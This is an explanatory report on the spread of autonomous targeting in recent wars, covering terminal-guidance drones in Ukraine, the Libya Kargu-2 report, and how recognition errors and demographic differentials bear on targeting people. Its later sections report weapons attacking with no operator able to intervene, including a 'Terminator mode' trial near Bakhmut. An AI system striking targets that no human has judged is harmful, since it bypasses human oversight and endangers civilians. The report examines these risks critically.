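# How autonomous targeting spread in recent wars, and what recognition errors mean for targeting people by identity

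## How a weapon can choose its own target, and two meanings of discrimination

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A simple early example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. It finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles without crew input during the engagement. Another is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that flies to an area, waits for an enemy radar to transmit and dives into it. For decades armed forces used such weapons mainly against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few civilians.

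Small drones have changed this since about 2020. Forces in Libya and Ukraine have flown drones that carry a camera and a computer able to process its images on board. Forces have a reason to let a drone finish an attack by itself because of jamming, which is radio noise that cuts the drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation. A few reports describe drones that also picked the target. In Gaza, Israel's army has reportedly used software to list people for attack. Tests of face recognition and person detection have found that many systems make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Identity-based targeting would bring these developments together. It means choosing people to attack by who they are or seem to be, based on their face, group membership or a software score.

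### The steps of an attack

An attack has six basic steps. People or machines have to search an area, detect an object that stands out from the background, identify it, decide to attack it, track it as it moves, and strike it.

International lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the procedure NATO uses for planned attacks. Analysts collect candidates and check the intelligence behind each one. Reviewers then assess whether each candidate is a lawful target, and commanders rank those that pass. Just before firing, the attacking units must confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list. On this account, selection is a series of filters, and an autonomous weapon takes over only the last few, because people have already decided what kinds of target to attack and where.

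Four arrangements divide the six steps differently between people and machines. Under remote control, an operator flies the drone using its video feed until impact. With terminal guidance, onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its attack on a target an operator has already chosen. In autonomous target selection, the weapon itself selects which object or person to strike, within an area or a list of target types that people set beforehand. With a decision-support system, software proposes targets, which humans approve or reject.

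| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator | Operator | Machine, in an area people set | Software, across images and records |
| Detect | Operator | Operator | Machine | Software |
| Identify | Operator | Operator | Machine | Software proposes, a human checks |
| Decide | Operator | Operator | People fix the type of target, the machine picks the instance | Human |
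| Track | Operator | Machine | Machine | Human or software |
| Strike | Operator | Machine | Machine | A separate weapon, on a human order |

The machine "decides" only in the sense that its software compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of sensor features taken to indicate a target, and triggers the strike when they match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, bases its definition of an autonomous weapon on this mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). That definition includes landmines but excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen. Sari would leave mines out, since a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets.

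Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection are distinct by definition, but they can be hard to tell apart once a weapon is in flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is no longer obvious that a person chose what they hit. An older US Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2023, addressed part of this problem. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost contact with its operator, it was not to select and attack anything an operator had not already selected. The directive also allowed supervised autonomous weapons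 to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack, but not to select humans as targets.

The hardware alone also doesn't show which arrangement is in use. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which a human orders each launch, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target itself. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, could arguably carry out a whole mission alone, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision. A camera and a processor in a drone's wreckage are therefore much stronger evidence of what the drone could do than of what its users let it do that day.

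The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters most when the software is wrong. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) considers a civilian whom the software labels a combatant. An autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, while a decision-support system leads to harm only if a human believes the label and acts on it. How well this check works depends on the human. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can lead the human to merely approve what the software recommends.

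### How a detector turns a picture into a target

Many of these systems rely on an object detector, a program that draws boxes around things in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. Its makers train it on a large collection of images in which people have already drawn and labelled boxes. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers step by step until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. The trained program receives a new camera image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and returns a list such as "truck, 0.83" and "car, 0.41", with the position of each box.

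A simple detector has a fixed list of classes. If an object's class isn't on the list, the detector either draws no box around it or labels it as something similar, so it may label an ambulance as a truck. The score measures how strongly the image resembles what the program learned to call a truck. It may not equal the chance that the label is right, and it doesn't measure whether an attack would be lawful.

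A threshold is the score above which a system reports a detection or a match. Suppose 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass beneath a drone, and the software gives each vehicle a score for "military truck".

| Threshold | Military trucks reported (of 20) | Military trucks missed | Civilian vehicles reported (of 1,000) | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18 | 2 | 50 | 74% |
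| 0.80 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0% |

A false positive is a civilian vehicle that the system classifies as a military truck, and a false negative is a military truck that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, because some civilian vehicles score higher than some muddy, half-hidden army trucks. Better training images or a better sensor can shrink this overlap in scores, but changing the threshold cannot. At a threshold of 0.95, the drone harms no civilian vehicles but misses 14 of 20 targets, which gives a commander under pressure a reason to lower the threshold.

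The share of reports that are wrong depends on the traffic as well as the detector. At a threshold of 0.50, the software wrongly reports only 5% of civilian vehicles, but almost three out of four of its reports are wrong because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by fifty to one. On a road with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its reports would be right at the same setting. A maker's accuracy figure therefore means little unless one also knows who and what else is in the area.

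### Vehicle, person, type of person, named individual

Recognising a vehicle, a person, a type of person and a named individual are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

To train a weapon to recognize a vehicle, its makers need pictures of that type of vehicle from many angles and distances, in different weather and under camouflage. An expert can check each label against the picture, and a tank's classification does not change. Ordinary vehicles are harder to classify as targets. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon set to target such trucks may well strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

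Training a system to detect people requires images of them standing, crouching and partly hidden, by day and by night, and street photographs supply many of these. The system then draws a box labeled "person" around anyone it detects, whether they are a soldier, a farmer or a prisoner.

To sort people into types, a program needs further labels, such as soldier, armed man, woman, child or member of an ethnic group. Somebody has to decide who belongs in each category, and the program learns whatever visible signs go along with that decision, such as a uniform, a rifle, clothing or body shape. These signs are imperfect, since some fighters wear no uniform and some civilians carry rifles. Some categories have no visible sign at all. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he remains protected, but if he takes them to help the enemy, he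 may lose that protection for as long as he takes part in the fighting. He could look the same on camera in both cases, so no number of images would teach a detector to tell them apart. Age and sex are also poor indicators of status. Sari notes that the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war does not accept that being a man of military age is by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

To target a named individual, the system needs a reference photograph of that person. Face recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers, computes a similarity score for two such sets, and again uses a threshold to determine what counts as a match. A watchlist search compares one face with those of many listed people. A false positive here means that the system mistakes a stranger for a listed person, which becomes more likely as the list grows because there are more people the stranger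 might resemble. Even a correct match can identify the wrong target if the person should not have been on the list.

Software can also single out individuals without using images. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists based on correlation, where the software flags a person if data on their daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. If those earlier suspicions were wrong, the software can wrongly flag new people as a result.

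### Telling civilians from combatants, and treating groups unequally

In the law of war, it is good for a weapon to "discriminate". The word refers to distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt the law presumes that a person is a civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

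Combatants are also protected from attack when they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The ICRC considers identifying such people one of the hardest tests for a machine. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it, and a person's status can change within seconds.

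When a weapon finds its own target, the ICRC holds that its users must make the legal judgements before they activate it, and must be sure that every strike it could make, in the whole area and for the whole time, would be lawful. Sari thinks this is incomplete. The duty to verify applies to the particular thing under attack, so it stays open until the weapon has found that thing, and the machine has to do part of the verification. This seems workable for the Harpy, because people decide in advance that a hostile air-defence radar is a lawful target, and the signal that triggers the strike is also the feature that defines the category. A weapon that recognises targets by their appearance relies on learned features instead, and in Sari's account its reliability depends on how well these match the legally relevant ones. Both positions are hard to apply when the targets are people. The ICRC's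 would require the user to foresee the status of everyone who might come into view, and Sari's would require the machine to detect that a man had just surrendered.

Legal standards do not translate into a threshold either. Sari finds that national manuals differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, France requires "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. On the invented road, only 18 of the 68 vehicles reported at a threshold of 0.50 are military, so most strikes would fail even the Norwegian standard, although 0.50 might look like "more likely than not".

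The other, everyday meaning of discrimination is unequal treatment of groups, or unequal error rates between them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles on the same road are farm lorries with canvas covers, and these account for 40 of the 50 false positives at the 0.50 threshold. The farmers then face an error rate of 20% and everyone else 1.25%, so the 5% average understates the risk to farmers and overstates it for everyone else. A difference of this kind between groups of people, for example by race, sex or age, is called a demographic differential. It can arise because the training images contained few members of a group, or because its members share a feature with the target.

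The two meanings of discrimination are distinct but related. A system that confuses civilians with fighters equally often in every group treats the groups alike, but may still be far too inaccurate to use lawfully. A system that recognised members of an ethnic group without error would be well suited to unlawful attacks, since ethnicity does not make anyone a combatant. Bias between groups can also make it harder to comply with the law. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that bias can undermine compliance with distinction, proportionality and above all precautions, and is likely to do so in subtler ways than the policy debate assumes. A plain case is a commander who knows that his system mistakes men from one community for fighters more often than men from other communities. If he relies on it unchanged, it is difficult to see how he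 has done everything feasible to verify his targets.

The evidence on how far weapons have taken over the six steps from their operators comes from wreckage, video, investigators' reports and the statements of armies and manufacturers, which vary widely in reliability. No public test measures how a fielded weapon's errors vary between groups, so we have to use tests of other systems to infer what the known recognition errors would mean if the target were a person. Most of those systems were built for cameras on streets, at borders and in phones.

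## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, four-propeller aircraft derived from hobby racing drones. A pilot in video goggles steers the drone into its target, where it explodes. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another sends back the camera picture. Losing either usually ruins the attack. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its missions. Jajcay (2025) reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and enemy jamming brought down 31%. Jamming therefore caused more than half of this one team's failures.

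### Why the link fails in the last seconds

In open air, a radio receiver twice as far from a transmitter picks up a quarter of the power. An attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards any jammer protecting the target, so the operator's signal weakens as the jammer's gets stronger. Suppose a jammer sits on a vehicle 10 km from the operator and transmits with the same power. When the drone is halfway there, the two signals reach it with equal strength. When it is 100 m from the vehicle, the jammer's signal is about 10,000 times stronger and drowns out the operator's commands.

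Jajcay found that drones began to lose their connection near the ground even without a jammer, because trees, buildings and hills came between them and an operator up to 10 km away. A pilot who expects this can point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way, but this is much less precise when the target is a doorway or a window.

Armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment. By autumn 2024, jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report published in The Christian Science Monitor. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV drone units were hitting 30% to 50% of their targets, and that new pilots could hit as few as 10%. The official said jamming was the main reason for these low rates.

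### A cable or a camera

Both armies get around jamming by replacing the radio link with a cable or by giving the drone software that can finish the attack without its pilot.

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the thread as light, so there is no radio signal to jam or for hills and walls to block, and the pilot sees the target until impact. A Ukrainian team commander told the Kyiv Independent that such drones are good for looking inside a large shed or hangar and striking at once if something is there.

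The main drawback is weight. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), while the FPV drones that Jajcay describes carry at most 1.5 kg of explosive, so makers must cut the charge or build a larger drone. The cable can also snag, or tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that 10 km of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone and that several pilots he knew resisted using these drones.

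The range of fibre-optic drones has grown but is still limited by the length of cable on the spool. Ukrainska Pravda put the usual range at 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and an analyst in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 km. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese firm now sells 100 km reels in Russia, but this doesn't show that any drone has flown that far in combat. In UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, the founder of the Ukrainian maker Vyriy estimated that only 10% to 30% of Ukrainian drones reached targets up to 15 km away. Based on intercepted radio traffic, he put the Russian figure at 80% for distances up to 20 km.

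Onboard vision uses the camera that the drone already carries and adds a small computer. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, concludes that the guidance on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, resists jamming about as well as a fiber-optic cable does while preserving range, explosive load and battery life. This holds for simple guidance, but more capable software needs more computing, which draws more power, adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, according to developers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

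| | Radio only | Fibre-optic cable | Onboard vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | About 10 km in Jajcay's team | Usually 15–25 km, sometimes up to 50 km | Whatever the aircraft can fly, up to 80 km for one Molniya version |
| Added weight | None | Spool of over 1 kg | Small computer |
| Explosive load | Up to 1.5 kg | Smaller, or a bigger drone | Little changed with simple tracking |
| Effect of a jammer at the target | Usually ends the attack | None | Cuts off the pilot, but the drone flies on |
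| Pilot's view at impact | Often lost | Kept | Often lost |

Neither fibre-optic cable nor targeting software has replaced the other. Ukrainska Pravda reported that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front in January 2026, although a former defence minister said the army had received 352,000 of them since the previous July. By September they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Fibre then became scarcer, and in November 2026 a Ukrainian drone company reported a tenfold rise in price, which Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* attributes to data-centre construction. If the shortage lasts, units will have a reason to choose software over cable even where they would prefer a pilot to watch until the end of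 the attack.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

With terminal guidance, the pilot first flies the drone by radio and finds a target on the video. The pilot marks it, and the software draws a box around that part of the picture. In each new video frame, the software looks for where the boxed shape has moved, shifts the box there, and steers towards it. While the link holds, the pilot can see whether the box is on the right object. As the drone descends, the jamming grows stronger and the link drops. The software needs no commands after the pilot marks the target, so the drone carries on and explodes against whatever the box now contains.

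In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described an attack that his drone finished after jamming cut the radio link. The target, 20 km away, appeared to be a Russian tank, and he said his unit could not have hit it without the additional guidance.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the distance at which the software can recognize a target had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 m in 11 seconds, 1 km in 36 seconds and 2 km in 72 seconds. Locking on from further away lets the drone deal with jammers that have a longer range, but it also lengthens the time in which the drone may fly with nobody able to stop it.

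Drones differ in what their software follows. According to CSIS's Russia study, the Molniya's system picks out a moving object that contrasts strongly with its background and corrects the drone's course towards it. The system does not classify the object, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus or a tractor. This makes it cheap and robust, but if the tracked shape changes, the software has no stored model of a tank to check it against.

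Mex's drone has something more like the object detectors described earlier. He told Pavlov and Hunder that its makers had trained the system on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that when he sets his mark from two or three kilometres out, the software adjusts it to the car. This helps a pilot working from a poor picture at long range. It also gives the software a small part in choosing the target, because if two cars stand near the mark, the adjustment may determine which one the drone hits.

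The two kinds of tracker should therefore fail in different ways, though no public test compares them. A tracker that follows contrast could switch to anything conspicuous nearby, while one trained on vehicle types would be more likely to switch to another vehicle of the same type. Soldiers in Ukraine drive ordinary cars and motorcycles, so civilians who own similar ones would then bear more of the risk, as the farmers with canvas-covered lorries did on the invented road.

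### From the Lancet to mass use

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition (an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target), brought this kind of guidance to the war. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of machine vision to the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. This software stores an image of the target and stays locked on it. Early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

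It is still unclear how much of a Lancet's final approach the software flies. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has said that upgraded Lancets hit fast targets, including Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such strike told CSIS that the drone's manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. But a Lancet operator said he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack, and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA Aero sells for civilian drones. The two accounts are compatible, since operators can leave the feature off, but video of a successful hit reveals little about whether a person or software was steering.

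Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and by that autumn the defence ministry had several dozen Ukrainian systems to choose from. One of the makers, NORDA Dynamics, sells software that lets a pilot pick a target through the camera and then has the drone complete the flight. The company said by then that it had sold more than 15,000 units to drone makers and delivered over 10,000. Even if that figure is accurate, 15,000 is under half a percent of the 4 million drones that Ukraine said it could build in a year. According to CSIS's Ukraine study, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, while the country built nearly 2 million drones. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told Reuters that autumn that he saw only "small scale application" on either side.

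Civilian engineers and volunteers designed the Molniya in garage workshops, and it was first reported in use at the front in May 2024. The Russian government then paid to expand production to large numbers and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. The airframe is made of foam and plywood, and the electronics are ordinary commercial parts. The first version cost about $300. A version with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000, compared with the usual estimate of $50,000 for a Lancet.

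CSIS reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025. The Molniyas would have cost $11 million at $5,000 each, which is probably too high for the plain attack version, and the Lancets would have cost $20 million. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions, so Russian units don't need to request a special model to get terminal guidance. Some Molniyas have since carried more capable AI, including one that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia.

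In November 2025 Pavlov and Hunder found that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones. The defence journalist David Axe writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that short-range FPV drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025. Fixed-wing drones that fly much further followed in 2026, and from that spring they attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. By August, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 kinds of strike system with AI or machine vision, according to *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором* in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The defence ministry aims to put such technology on every drone at the front, ForUA reported that month in *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*.

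There is no public count of AI-guided strikes. Ukraine says their number rose tenfold in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026). The claim comes from a party to the war and doesn't include a starting number.

### More of the attack moves on board

Longer-range drones do more than hold a lock on a target, because jamming can make them lose their way long before the last few hundred metres. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War complained in 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to stay connected from launch onwards. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, published by Euromaidan Press, includes the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of its solution. An operator first flies the drone to a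 set area. Software then compares the ground below with stored satellite images to work out where the drone is, searches the video for military equipment, and places a tracking marker on what it recognises.

In this account the software marks the target, a step that Mex performs himself. Whether a person must then confirm the mark separates terminal guidance from autonomous target selection. In an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), Axe reports that the Hornet, an American-designed drone in Ukrainian service, can find targets by itself and that the operator only has to approve the ones it designates. Pavlov and Hunder note that Ukraine has also said a human must make any decision to strike. The ministry's description of the longer-range drones, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, includes no approval step between the marker and the dive. The ministry may have simplified the description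 for the public, or the operator may give consent by sending the drone to that area, which would come close to the autonomous target selection that Ukraine has separately tested.

In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published a report from the front by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). It quotes an enthusiastic user, who says that the pilot may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and is already putting a square on it. The headline goes further than the quotation, which describes software that finds and marks a target for a pilot. Even so, a pilot who can't see the target has little basis for rejecting the square, so the pilot's approval offers little protection against the automation bias that Blanchard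 and Bruun describe.

### Fewer drones per hit

The strongest argument for terminal guidance is that it saves drones. CSIS's Ukraine study reports that onboard navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and one or two at 75%.

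The starting hit rate in the CSIS figures is uncertain. Jajcay's team hit 43% of its targets without this guidance, and the official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 put most units at 30–50%. With the guidance, a team like Jajcay's would go from a little over two drones per hit to about one and a third, a useful reduction but far from the sixfold one that the CSIS figures suggest. The rates also come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who want the technology to succeed, not from a controlled comparison of the same units against the same targets. "Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS says that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point on the target.

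Autonomous functions also let soldiers with less training use these drones. Jajcay wrote that a highly proficient FPV pilot may need months of training, while CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### How the sceptics have fared

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It had good evidence from a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years and told a Ukrainian outlet that the technology was still "raw". He said that drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 m, and that guidance worked better on fixed-wing aircraft than on quadcopters. The institute argued that both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones because these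 were simple and could be made in large numbers.

The judgement about scale was out of date within months. By September 2025 Russia was launching more than 2,000 Molniya-2 drones in a single month, all with tracking software, and by mid-2026 Ukrainian drones with AI guidance were attacking convoys far behind the front. Some of the disagreement was always about definitions, because the institute did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to choose its target, which would exclude the simple Molniya even today.

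Its point about fibre has held up better. Axe argues that AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described, but the National Guard switched to cable more than a year after Jajcay's tour, when AI guidance was already widespread. Units evidently still value an unbroken connection enough to accept a kilogram of spool.

Some doubts about reliability also remain. In spring 2026 an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, and that the training models were "not good right now". Another programmer said that detection becomes much less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels. But the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems said his model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, and demonstrated it with pictures that had percentages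 above the vehicles. Those percentages appear to be confidence scores, which do not measure how often the program is right.

### What goes wrong, and what nobody can correct

Software can lose a target when smoke or a tree hides it, or when the picture is too poor. It can also switch to another object, as the Lancet did when it hit the debris. Developers told Euromaidan Press that a system without enough training on different weather might fail when snow covers the ground. The same outlet quotes a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War on Russian crews who repainted their aircraft to try to confuse drones that use image recognition. Russian vehicles have also appeared with zebra stripes. Ukraine's ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys, but gives no error rate. Sources disagree about the effect of bad weather. Trench Art's *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming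 Can Ground Them* (2025), also by Axe, says AI-guided drones fly through fog that stops piloted ones, while CSIS's Ukraine study lists sensor faults in harsh weather among the reasons for slow adoption.

While the radio link is up, a pilot can catch many of these mistakes. CSIS says Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions, and treats this as a safeguard. But an override travels over the same link as every other command. Terminal guidance is meant for when that link is gone, so operators can't override the software while it is flying the drone alone.

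When the link drops, only tracking and striking remain of the six steps of an attack, and the pilot can no longer revise the decision. If a pilot marks a military truck from 1 km away and the link drops ten seconds later, the drone still has 26 seconds to fly. In that time a family car may pull up beside the truck, or the truck's crew may climb out with their hands raised. A closer view might also have shown a red cross on the truck's side. A pilot connected by cable could steer away, but the software keeps tracking the truck because its task does not include checking who is nearby. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Without a picture, the pilot cannot see new evidence of either.

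Older weapons have the same limit. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and commanders must allow for that before they fire. The comparison holds when the drone hits what the pilot marked, but a tracker, unlike a shell, can change its aim in flight. It can move from an object that a person judged to be a lawful target to one that nobody has judged. The legal duty to verify the target is then not met, even though the pilot did everything correctly. With only a radio link, a jammed drone would most likely crash short of the target, so terminal guidance completes attacks that would otherwise have failed, including some that a pilot with a clear view would have abandoned.

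It is also hard to find out how often these drones hit something their pilots never marked. The jamming that cuts off commands can also cut off the video, so the pilot may never see what the drone hit. NORDA Dynamics' chief operating officer told Reuters in 2024 that strikes could not always be confirmed for this reason. He could name only three tanks that had definitely been destroyed in attacks using the company's software, along with many strikes on logistics targets. Sometimes a second drone overhead films the impact. When none does, a wrong hit may be recorded as a miss or even as a success, so the success rates that armies and manufacturers quote cannot show how common wrong hits are.

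## Two reports of drones that attacked soldiers unsupervised, in Libya and Ukraine

With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target before the software takes over. The Harpy, which is decades older, finds a radar by its signal and dives on it without anyone approving that particular target.

A radar makes an unusually good target profile. It has to send out radio pulses to work, and their frequency and rhythm differ between types of radar, so the weapon only has to compare a few measurements with stored values. Few civilian objects produce similar measurements. People give off no comparable signal. A camera or heat sensor picks up shape, warmth and movement, which soldiers share with everyone else, and a person's legal status may not show at all. Even a radar's profile covers only the radar itself, so the Harpy cannot detect a school next door, and the people who launch it have to take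 the school into account beforehand.

Its successor, the Harop, can still home in on radar signals, but it also carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the video, pick a target and call off the dive. The camera made it possible to attack targets that transmit nothing, such as vehicles, and the maker relied on a person to choose those targets. In April 2016 an Azerbaijani Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people.

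Two published accounts describe small drones with cameras that attacked soldiers with no operator involved. One is about Libya in 2020 and the other is about Ukraine in 2024.

### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

In 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked the capital, Tripoli. The UN-recognised government there drove them back in 2020 with Turkish help. The Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates breaches of the UN arms embargo for the Security Council, described the retreat in a March 2021 report (S/2021/229). The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find"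 capability.

The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that carries a camera and a small explosive charge. STM's brochure said it could operate autonomously or manually, with image processing and machine learning on board. After the Panel's report drew attention, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button. STM had reason to emphasize the drone's autonomy to buyers and to play it down in response to headlines about killer robots. The two statements could both be true if "autonomous" in the brochure meant that the drone could fly its route and follow a marked target by itself.

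The Panel joined piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons with an "or" and did not specify which of them hit whom, though several headlines in May 2021 announced that a drone had hunted down a person without orders. "Remotely engaged" usually implies that a person operated the weapon from a distance. The Panel's remark about programming describes what the weapon could do, and a drone with terminal guidance also attacks without a data connection once its pilot has marked a target. The Panel gave no date or place for any autonomous attack and named no victim. It mentioned heavy casualties a paragraph later but did not tie them to the Kargu-2.

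The Panel's job helps explain this vagueness. Supplying the Kargu-2 to Libya breached the embargo whatever mode the drone flew in, so the Panel had to establish that it was there but didn't need to establish who or what had picked its targets. The Panel may have had confidential evidence about that, but it has published none. The passage supports only the conclusion that one side had a weapon that might have been able to attack people by itself.

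### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian account rests on a single interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, which Matthew Sparkes published in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. They spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes Kokhanovskyy as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up.

Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. Nobody could watch or intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’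 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying in the interview that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and "everything it sees will be killed". The unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and these found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he made clear that he was not present and that a military unit had run the trial. Other outlets tended to omit this. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports him saying that "his aircraft" did the killing. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls him a manufacturer who "confirmed" the deaths, and changes "a couple of soldiers" to two. dev.ua names him as a co-owner of a company called Aero Center, but does not connect the company to the test. He said, "We tried it. It was a test. We never implemented it more widely." By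 "we" he could have meant his company, the army or Ukraine in general.

The date is also slightly uncertain. Glavnoe places the trial during counteroffensive operations, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were the ones attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local attack or been wrong by a year.

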